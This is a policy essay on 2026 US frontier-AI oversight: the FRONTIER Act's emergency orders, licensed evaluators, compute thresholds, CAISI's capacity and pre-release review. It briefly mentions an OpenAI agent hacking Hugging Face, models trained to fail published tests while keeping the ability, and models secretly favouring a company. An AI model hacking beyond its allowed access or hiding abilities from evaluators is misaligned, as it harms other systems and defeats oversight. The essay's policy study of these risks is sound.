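Review before internal use takes place once evaluators have a model to test. It covers theft of the weights, misuse by employees and accidents with models that act on their own. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face showed that these dangers are real. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the incident led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek new language in the bill on containing models. However, internal testing cannot show everything that millions of outsiders will try, and requiring approval for every new version may interrupt ordinary research. Developers also have to run a model to test it, so the rule would need an exception for secure testing.

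Review at release can use the best evidence, because evaluators can examine the finished model together with its safeguards. It is also the last chance to stop a developer from publishing the weights. But it does nothing about harm inside the company, and the evidence may no longer apply once the developer adds a feature or retrains the model. The FRONTIER Act bill would partly address this by requiring a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", which can include publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. An approval system would need a similar rule for when a cleared model must be reviewed again.

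Some risks arise only after release. Under the bill, an emergency order would by default cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An unrelated company that had distilled the model could carry on until the Secretary issued a separate order against it, which would be possible only if the company's model was above the 10^26 threshold.

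The right stage for review depends on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated "High" but during development for one rated "Critical". A law could work the same way, with a review at release for most frontier models and an earlier one for models that appear close to a more dangerous level. Regulators would then need the company's internal test results during development, which a rule that covers only release would not provide.

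### Compute first, capability second

In a two-stage design, evaluators test the models above a compute threshold, and officials use the results to decide which models to hold. Suppose that only 50 of the 200 models in the earlier example exceed the threshold, including all 10 dangerous ones. The test still catches 8 dangerous models and misses 2, but it wrongly holds only 4 harmless models instead of 19. But if 5 of the dangerous models are small distilled ones below the threshold, the test catches only 4 and the other 6 are released. A better test could catch at most one of those 6, because the other 5 are never tested.

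For this reason the compute line should be fairly low and the initial test cheap. A line at 10^25 would send more harmless models for testing than one at 10^26, but most of them would need only a short check. The law would also need a way to reach models below the line. It could require developers to report a model if they distilled it from one already under review, or if their own tests found a dangerous ability. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold.

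The American arrangements of 2026 each lack part of this design. The FRONTIER Act bill would use compute to decide which developers it covers and would allow an emergency order when a catastrophic risk is imminent, but it would not require a government test between those two stages. The voluntary scheme under the executive order of 2 June uses a capability test to decide which models it covers, but it has no compute threshold to determine which models officials should test.

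*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would reverse the roles of compute and testing, making compute the main trigger for a pause and using capability tests only to adjust the threshold. Its reason is that tests check for known dangers and can miss unknown ones. This criticism of testing is fair, especially for models far larger than any built before. But a pause based on compute alone would stop every model above the threshold, however harmless, and would miss a dangerous distilled model below it. Such a pause makes most sense for people who think training above a certain scale is too dangerous to allow at all, and they would need a limit on training, since a review at release would come too late.

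## Who should set the thresholds and judge whether a model crosses them?

Setting and applying a threshold involves deciding how much risk from a model is acceptable, turning that decision into a test, and applying the test to a particular model. No single institution is good at all three. A legislature should choose the acceptable risk, because that is a political choice. A civilian agency is best placed to write the test, with help from intelligence agencies on the parts that have to stay secret. Outside evaluators can apply it, as long as developers do not pick them. The FRONTIER Act bill comes closest to this arrangement, but it lets each developer choose its own evaluator.

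### Three jobs that are easy to confuse

Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. It first has to decide how much help is too much by weighing the chance of a disaster against what the models could do for medicine. Scientists then have to choose something to measure, such as how many steps of a laboratory procedure novices plan correctly with and without a model. Finally, evaluators have to run that trial on a particular model and report the result. Virologists know far more than senators about designing the trial, but that expertise doesn't give them a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear.

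A technical expert can end up making the political choice. If novices get 20% of the steps right alone and 35% right with the model, the model fails under a 30% limit and passes under a 40% limit. Scientific evidence can't settle which limit is correct, so whoever picks the number is also deciding how much risk is acceptable.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the acceptable risk? | Who writes the test? | Who applies it? |
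|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | The developer | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outsiders it invites |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody: the order has no standard for refusing a release | The NSA director sets the threshold, using a classified process | The federal government, if the developer takes part |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Congress, in general terms | Developers and IVOs, within an Under Secretary's rules | IVOs, though only the Commerce Secretary can restrict a model |
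| EU AI Act | Mostly the developer, though the Commission can demand action over a serious risk | The developer, and the Commission for its own evaluations | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses |

### How much risk would Congress accept?

Under the US House of Representatives bill, an independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether a very large developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this loosely, as enough protection for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

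Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would still refuse that risk, particularly if the developer kept much of the benefit and others bore the harm. The bill also leaves open who would estimate the benefits and how to compare money with lives. The Under Secretary and the IVOs would therefore have to make many of the decisions that Congress appears to have made already.

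If a standard ignored benefits, a remote danger could hold back a model that speeds up vaccine research. Congress could instead keep the balancing test and add a ceiling that no benefit could justify exceeding, such as a maximum yearly probability of mass deaths. American nuclear regulators already use numerical safety goals, though they have much better data on reactor failures than anyone has on AI. A ceiling for AI would depend on rough estimates, but officials would at least have to state them.

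### How the candidates compare

| Body | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Openness | Access to secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Weak on technical detail | Often years | Answers to voters, but companies lobby it | High | Limited, mostly through committees |
| Civilian agency | Depends on its budget | Months for a public rule | Good from developers, weaker from the president | High if it must consult the public | Some, if staff have clearances |
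| Intelligence agency | Strong on cyberattacks, weaker on biology | Can be fast | Good from developers, but it may want to use the models | Very low | Best access to government secrets |
| Licensed private evaluators | Good, but few people have it | Weeks or months | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Moderate, with redacted reports | Company secrets if the law grants access |
| Developers | Highest | Fastest | None | Low unless a law requires more | Their own secrets, but little intelligence |

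Developers know the most about frontier safety, but they also have the worst conflict of interest. A commentary in Fortune (2026) concedes that most of the expertise is inside the companies, and argues that the FRONTIER Act would help build a separate profession outside them. That profession would need a legal right to examine the models. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. The bill would give IVOs timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would require them to describe in their reports any important limit a developer placed on that access.

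### The NSA's classified threshold

Under the White House order of 2 June, the NSA director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The classified tests used for that decision measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

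A developer that joins the voluntary framework can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so the developer may learn that its model is above the threshold but not how far above or why. It can't repeat the test, find a mistake in it, or check that officials treated a competitor the same way.

Secrecy does keep the tests from helping attackers, most obviously when a task is built on a real, unpatched flaw. If the NSA published the tasks, a developer could also train its model to fail them without removing the underlying ability.

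Those reasons justify hiding the tasks much more than hiding the threshold. The NSA could describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI does for its "High" and "Critical" levels, and publish old tasks once they were harmless. It could show the rest to developers' employees with security clearances, or to a cleared panel from outside government.

Designation currently leads only to voluntary early access. Secrecy would matter much more if a statute let officials block a model for exceeding the NSA's threshold, because the developer would have to contest the decision without seeing the evidence.

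The NSA is independent of AI companies, but it may want to use the models it judges, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that secretly favours an AI company, but less incentive to catch one that secretly favours the officials in charge of the testing. This is an argument for letting someone outside the executive branch see at least some of the test results.

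### Public rules under the FRONTIER Act bill

The House bill would give most of the rule-making to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, then review them at least once a year. Under the usual federal procedure, officials would have to publish a draft and consider public comments. This process is slower than a decision by the NSA director, but developers and their critics could see the rule and argue about it.

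Each large developer would identify its own risk thresholds in its framework, and each organisation applying for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, so the Under Secretary would not write most of the tests. The Under Secretary would grant a licence only after finding every part of the applicant's plan adequate. The plan would have to explain how the methods will keep up with new technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete.

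This arrangement lets evaluators improve a test without waiting for a new regulation. But two IVOs could use different tests, so one might approve safeguards that the other would reject, and a developer choosing between them would prefer the more lenient one. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem through the bill's minimum requirements for assessments, for example by making every IVO run the same core tests.

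The assessments may also come too late for a particular release. An IVO would have to report at least every six months, while leading laboratories average about two months between releases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a developer could release three models between routine reports. The IVO would have to send an extra report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and the Under Secretary could order an assessment at any time, but neither provision would require an assessment of a new model before its release.

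The Under Secretary would also have limited independence. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and, after consulting them, could issue an emergency order even if they disagreed.

### A threshold that can only go up

The Under Secretary can raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. This power is oddly matched to the bill's criteria, under which the Under Secretary must cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The Under Secretary must also take better training methods into account, which are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold.

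Suppose that new methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After three years, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need:

10^26 × (1/2)^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

That is an eighth of the bill's threshold. A company could train an equally dangerous model without becoming a frontier developer, so it would not have to publish a report or hire an IVO. The Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order against the model either, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

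The restriction does have advantages. A small company could plan around the threshold without worrying that an official would lower it, and Congress would keep control over which companies it regulates. The most capable models will probably keep using more compute, so the bill would still cover them. Smaller models also tend to gain dangerous abilities after larger ones do, which gives defenders time to prepare. That time helps with software flaws, which companies can patch, but much less with pathogens.

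A mistaken increase would be easier to fix. A later Under Secretary could probably repeal the regulation and return the threshold to 10^26, though the bill doesn't address this. The Under Secretary could never set it below that figure.

Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold but limit that power. For example, the Under Secretary might first have to publish evidence that smaller models had become dangerous, and the change could expire after a year unless Congress approved it. Alternatively, Congress could copy the EU and let officials designate particular models below the threshold, without covering harmless models of the same size.

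### Can CAISI do the testing?

CAISI is the obvious civilian body to run government tests, but it receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing power.

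Five developers have testing agreements with CAISI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If each released a model every two months, CAISI would have to test 30 models a year, with about $333,000 for each even if its entire budget went to testing. If each review took 30 days, two or three would be under way at almost any time. CAISI might be able to check most models briefly on that budget. The work on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 was more demanding because officials had to test safeguards, discuss changes with the developer and then test again.

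CAISI's recent record is hard to judge because it has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also CAISI's acting director. The government has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

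Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials could alter or hide findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. More money would help with the workload, but a developer or a court would have less reason to trust a test result if the White House could change it. Tech Policy Press reports that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an awkward role for an organisation that might have to fail a company's model.

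CAISI already gets help from private companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI worked with CAISI to publish DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge chemistry risks. Such partnerships are a sensible way to add expertise, but they can create conflicts of interest, since Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025.

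In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Obernolte to write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make CAISI's existence more secure, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

### When developers pay their evaluators

Private evaluators could take on much of this work. The law professor Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the case for these proposals, which is that private evaluators are closer to the technology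 than any agency and that competition pushes them to improve their methods.

Competition works badly if the customer wants a lenient result. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a very large developer would "retain" its own IVO, which in practice means choosing and paying it. Few developers would be large enough to need one, so losing a client could cost an IVO much of its income. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings.

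The bill has several protections against this. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and report its sources of funding. It would send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, which would leave the developer less room to negotiate over the findings. It would lose its licence if models it had verified proved to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs were really independent.

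The threat of losing a licence is weaker than it looks, because someone has to discover the evaluator's failure first. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient evaluator could do good business for years before anything went wrong. The bill bans developers from tying an annual auditor's pay to the result, but it has no matching ban for IVOs and leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Congress should extend the ban to IVOs, which would be easy to do.

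AI Frontiers proposes replacing IVOs with mandatory liability insurance. An insurer would then risk its own money when it judges a developer to be safe, which gives it a reason to look for problems. But an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times that limit or a hundred.

Evaluators' social and ideological ties can also threaten their independence. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. These ties could bias an evaluator towards a company or towards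 overstating danger. But banning everyone with such ties would leave very few qualified people. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues think a blanket ban would probably be impractical and undesirable. They want evaluators to disclose and manage their conflicts, keep full control of what they write, and refuse payments that depend on the result.

Developers and states have begun to arrange outside evaluation without waiting for Congress. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, although Kalkar and colleagues report tensions over what the evaluators may publish. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by outside auditors who are financially independent of them. Connecticut's pilot scheme will approve up to five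 IVOs. Accounts conflict on whether California's SB 813 passed. Kalkar and colleagues list it as a voluntary scheme for designating IVOs that became law in September, while AI Frontiers says the bill failed.

### Taking the choice away from developers

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed that developers should keep paying for evaluations but lose the power to choose who does them. Their plan has several steps:

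1. A law requires companies to pay fees into a common fund, with higher fees for more complex assessments.
2. An oversight body, which may be public or private, decides which evaluators qualify and for what kind of work.
3. A separately governed fund administrator invites qualified evaluators to submit plans. It checks their expertise and security before comparing their prices.
4. The administrator assigns an evaluator. The company can object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
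5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes each stage of the work, whatever the findings.

Parts of this plan have worked elsewhere. American public companies pay fees that support the board overseeing their auditors, and drug companies have paid for FDA reviews since 1992. The Federation of American Scientists made a related proposal in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The closest precedent is a board that would have assigned credit rating agencies to securities. The US Senate voted for it in 2010, but the final law required only a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the system.

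The full plan would be slow to build. It also calls for bodies to certify evaluators, validate their methods and settle disputes, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these bodies do not yet exist. Bidding for each assessment might take too long for a developer that releases a model every two months. The administrator could instead assign an evaluator to each developer for a year or two, then rotate the assignments.

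Congress could also make a smaller change to the FRONTIER Act bill by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers. That would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it would let the Under Secretary, a political appointee, assign a harsh one to a company the administration disliked. Random assignment among qualified IVOs would prevent both problems. It would need at least three or four IVOs able to assess a frontier developer, which the current shortage of evaluators may not allow.

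## What procedure should a decision to block a model follow?

A good procedure would give officials a fixed period to object before a release, let them extend it once for stated reasons, and make them prove their case. It would also include an emergency stop for dangers that appear later. The FRONTIER Act bill has a detailed emergency stop but no government review before release. OpenAI's blueprint includes a pre-release review but gives the reviewer no power to stop anything.

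### What happens when officials run late?

The choice of procedure matters most when officials fail to decide on time. If the law requires approval, the model stays unreleased, as a new drug does. If the law gives officials a right to object, the developer can release the model once a waiting period has passed without an objection. If the law provides only an emergency stop, the developer can release the model at any time, and officials have to act after the release.

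| Procedure | If officials do nothing | Who pays for delay? | Who lives with the uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The model stays unreleased | The developer and its future users | The developer, which can't plan a launch date |
| Release unless officials object in time | The developer can release it after the deadline | The developer until the deadline, then the public if the review was unfinished | Mostly the public, which may get an untested model |
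| Emergency stop | The model stays available | The public, until officials act | Customers, who could lose the model overnight |

Suppose an agency can finish two reviews a month but developers submit three models a month. Under an approval rule, 12 models will be waiting after a year, and the next one to arrive will wait about six months. If developers can release after 30 days without an answer, no model waits longer than that, but developers release a third of them without a finished review. If the government has only an emergency stop, there is no queue because no review is required, but officials may first hear of a danger from another company, as they did with Fable 5.

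Approval can be slow even when a product has a long record elsewhere. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. But the FDA uses a lighter procedure for clinical trials. A company can usually start testing a new drug in people 30 days after filing its plans, unless the agency orders a hold. American merger law is similar. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they must go to court to block the deal.

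A right to object has two weaknesses. Officials who expect to miss the deadline could object to everything, which would turn the procedure back into an approval rule. Requiring written reasons for each objection would make that harder. A developer could also use up the review period by submitting its test results late, so the period should start only when the file is complete. A 2025 bill for mandatory federal evaluations partly addressed such delays. It would have required developers to provide code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

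### OpenAI's blueprint

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Khan, who marked up the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this evaluation the operational heart of the framework. The evaluation would become mandatory once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, and a statute would set a deadline for it. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

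The developer could also release the model even if CAISI finished on time and found a serious danger, because CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded, and it could still be liable for severe harm.

Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo one. Khan also objects that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. A missed deadline would harm the public beyond delaying the report, because the developer would have no findings to publish, and disclosure is the blueprint's main check on a release.

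OpenAI's approach prevents one government office from deciding which models people can use, which Khan accepts is a legitimate aim. It also protects a developer from an agency that Congress has failed to fund. Khan suggests replacing the automatic approval with a time-limited extension. If the first period were 30 days and the extension another 30, a developer would know it had to wait at most 60 days. That is still a long delay for laboratories that release a model about every two months. The extension would also need a firm deadline, or an underfunded agency could use it to delay releases indefinitely.

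### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the US House bill would let the Commerce Secretary stop or restrict a model in two stages. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then issue a final order only while the provisional order was in force, and only with a full written finding.

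Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum period for this, so it doesn't clearly rule out the 90 minutes that Anthropic got in June. If the danger left no time for notice, the Secretary could skip it, but would have to explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

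Unlike Lutnick's unexplained letter to Anthropic, even a provisional order under section 8 would have to state its preliminary basis, the conduct that creates the danger and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. If the developer could remove the danger by changing something, the order would have to describe the change.

The order would take effect when the developer received it. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary could appoint someone else to run the hearing but would still be responsible for the decision, so the official who issued the order would also judge it.

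The table follows the slowest route, in which everyone uses all the time available.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order and must comply with its terms |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides, 30 days after the request |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order, just before the provisional one runs out |
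| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed |
| 134 | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing sooner, because the order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision if that date falls before day 45. A request on day 1 should produce a decision by day 31, and the order would then lapse by day 38. If the developer never asks for a hearing, the Secretary has more freedom and could issue the final order as early as day 11.

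Section 8 limits how long the Secretary can block a model without reaching a decision. If the Secretary misses the deadline for deciding, the Secretary can't issue a final order, and the provisional order lapses on day 45. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

A final order can last much longer. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding based on the facts at that point. With three renewals, the order in the table would last until day 404. The developer has no right to a new hearing at each renewal, though it can go to court once there is a final order.

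The developer can also ask the Secretary at any time to rescind the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift all or the relevant part of the order if the developer has met the order's conditions or if lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. This may be the fastest way to get an order lifted. If section 8 had governed the Fable 5 shutdown of 12 June, a developer that requested both rescission and a hearing that day would have been owed an answer on rescission by 26 June and a hearing decision by 12 July. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, so the hearing might have come too late to help.

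Asking the Secretary to rescind an order gives a developer fewer protections than a hearing. At a hearing, the Secretary must share all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence supports it. The bill requires neither for a rescission request. After refusing one request, the Secretary can also summarily reject later ones that aren't based on new facts.

The public might learn very little during the first 45 days, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions, but not provisional orders. Customers would notice if a popular model disappeared, but they would have no way of knowing about an order against a model that only its developer was using.

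### What would the Secretary have to prove?

Under the bill, an evaluator (IVO) would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, while the Secretary would ask only whether there is an imminent catastrophic risk and would not have to consider benefits.

The tests could lead to opposite results. The model in the earlier example, with $50 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, would pass the IVO's test. But a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale could well count as "foreseeable and material", so the Secretary might still be able to block it. A model with few benefits and a risk that will take years to develop could fail the IVO's test. The IVO could then call for corrective action, but the Secretary could not block the model until the risk became imminent.

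The bill doesn't make clear when a catastrophic risk counts as imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a chance of future harm. Read literally, this definition doesn't require the disaster to be near. A Secretary could argue that a model which might help someone make a pathogen next year already presents the risk today. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless in a section about emergencies. Congress should specify whether the harm itself must be near.

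At the hearing, the Secretary has a light burden of proof and must show only that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a company from government work, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a lower standard than "more likely than not."

A light burden of proof makes sense for the first few weeks, because officials with credible evidence that a model can help someone attack a power grid should not have to finish a long study before acting. A light burden is harder to defend for an order that officials can renew indefinitely, because by then they have had time to run better tests. Congress could keep "adequate evidence" as the standard for the provisional order and require the Secretary to show that the danger more likely than not exists before issuing or renewing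 a final one.

The bill also weakens its own requirement for technical evidence. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published, but can skip the assessment if there are none. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute, because they would soon be out of date. That justifies letting officials revise the methods, but not letting them publish none. Requiring the Secretary to publish methods and update them regularly would preserve the flexibility and give developers something to test against.

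### Internal use and derived models

Section 8 covers development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary could therefore restrict an unreleased model if it threatened a catastrophe from inside the laboratory, a danger that a review at launch would miss. A total ban on internal use could hinder repairs, however, because the developer's engineers might need to run the model to test them. An order can apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, so the Secretary could exempt repair work. For a public model, the Secretary could block cybersecurity requests but still allow questions about tax.

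By default, the order would cover a model trained largely on the blocked model's outputs only if the developer built it after receiving the order. A company that had distilled a smaller copy a week earlier could therefore keep offering it. The Secretary could add that copy to the order only if it was above the bill's compute threshold, and many distilled models are not.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million per violation over a 45-day provisional order. Wilfully breaking one could bring up to 10 years in prison. With penalties this large, most developers would probably comply with an order before contesting it, which makes the quality of the hearing more important.

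### Closing the other federal routes

The bill would make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued for that reason under another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This provision looks like a direct response to the events of June 2026. Officials could avoid it by giving a different reason for the order.

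Lutnick, for instance, relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could send the same kind of letter and cite the risk of diversion to the Russian military. The developer would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which would be difficult if the letter gave no explanation. Congress could prevent this by covering any restriction based on what a model can do, though that might also disable ordinary export controls on weights.

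The clause would do even less about informal pressure. It covers any action whose purpose or effect is to limit a model, which could include the request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6. But nobody could have enforced that request, so calling it unenforceable would change nothing. OpenAI could sue, but it might be unwilling to because it wanted the officials' goodwill.

Congress would also have to reconcile section 8 with competing bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If both bills passed, Homeland Security could use its power over imminent catastrophic risks only if the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to section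 8. The Kill Switch Act makes one useful addition by requiring developers to maintain the ability to slow down or shut off their models, since an emergency order is of little use if the developer cannot reliably carry it out.

### Must anyone decide before a release?

Sexton correctly objects that the FRONTIER Act bill never requires the government or an IVO to decide, before a release, whether to block it. The bill does require a large developer's safety framework to cover how the company decides whether to deploy a model, so the company, which has the most to gain from a launch, makes the decision.

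An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary could then do nothing and would not have to explain why. Sexton adds that leaving the decision with the Secretary delays enforcement and exposes it to politics. If the Secretary had to answer every referral in writing within a few days, a refusal to act would at least be on the record.

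Sexton would instead require an independent evaluation of whether a model is safe to release. Any decision to block or release it would be temporary and as reversible as possible. He doesn't say what should happen if the evaluator misses its deadline, so it is unclear whether his proposal would work more like drug approval or merger review. Supporters of an emergency power could reply that most models are harmless, so requiring a decision on each one would take up scarce experts' time. A short initial test would take less of their time without leaving the decision entirely to the developer.

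The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly complains that the bill would inform officials about many incidents but let them act only on large ones. Developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt, but the Secretary could issue an order only over a potential catastrophe. This describes the threshold fairly, although the Secretary would not have to wait for a catastrophe. A small incident could be good evidence that a much larger one is likely.

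Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the government restrict a model if it poses substantial risks to public safety or if its developer has violated clear standards. A violation is usually easier to prove than a prediction of disaster. In September the group and allies including Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders asking for standards set by the government and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

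The SAFE AI Act is closer to this approach. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Her co-sponsor Celeste Maloy wants companies to show that they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. Together with the draft's federal standards, the penalties would let officials act against a developer that broke a rule without waiting for an emergency. Jacobs's phrase also requires the danger itself to be immediate. If the final text keeps that wording, it will be clearer than the FRONTIER Act's definition.

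Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on the same day as the SAFE outline, according to Targeted News Service. Under the July version, the Under Secretary would set binding minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, but each developer would choose its own risk thresholds. A developer that met those requirements might still have to guess what the Secretary would consider too dangerous. Under the SAFE draft, it could at least check its model against a federal standard.

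### What remains after the weights are public?

After others have downloaded a model's weights, the Secretary can still order the developer to take down its own copies, stop helping people use the model and hold back the next version. These orders would slow the model's spread but could not reverse it.

The order would not bind anyone acting independently of the developer, so it would not reach most people who already had the weights. It might cover a website that kept distributing the files at the developer's request, but not a stranger who had copied them independently. The Secretary couldn't issue a separate order against that stranger, because section 8 applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. For the same reason, section 8 would not cover a cloud company that only runs other people's models.

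Officials would then have to reduce the harm in other ways. They could warn software companies about the flaws the model can find, ask laboratories that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully, and prosecute people who use the model to commit crimes. These measures would help more against cyberattacks than against a new pathogen. Officials would also have less information because, as Khan points out, a developer can't observe incidents involving weights that other people are running.

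The bill gives officials little chance to act before publication. The new public report it requires can come out at the same time as the weights, and thousands of people may have downloaded the model before an official reads it. Giving the normal notice before a provisional order is also risky, because a developer that expects a ban could publish the weights first. To prevent this, the Secretary would have to recognise the danger in time and skip the notice.

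A waiting period that applied only to weights would solve much of this problem. A developer could offer the model through its own servers at once, give the government 30 days' notice before publishing the weights, and go ahead if officials had not objected. During that time, officials could study how people were using the model while the developer could still switch it off. The delay would mostly burden researchers and small companies that need the weights. The rule would not stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad, but it would give American officials a chance to act before an American release became irreversible.

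## Who can challenge a block or a release in court?

A developer can usually challenge a government order that blocks its model, and a customer that loses access often can too. Hardly anyone can challenge a decision to allow a release, because American courts rarely hear claims based on fear of a future harm that everyone shares. Even a developer may be unable to get a ruling, either because Congress has removed the ordinary kind of review or because officials lift the block before a judge can decide the case.

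### What a plaintiff has to show

Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing. The Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that the plaintiff must have a concrete injury that has already happened or is imminent, that the defendant must have caused it, and that a court must be able to remedy it. An engineer who can't do her job because a model has gone offline has such an injury, but someone who merely thinks the government was wrong to switch it off does not.

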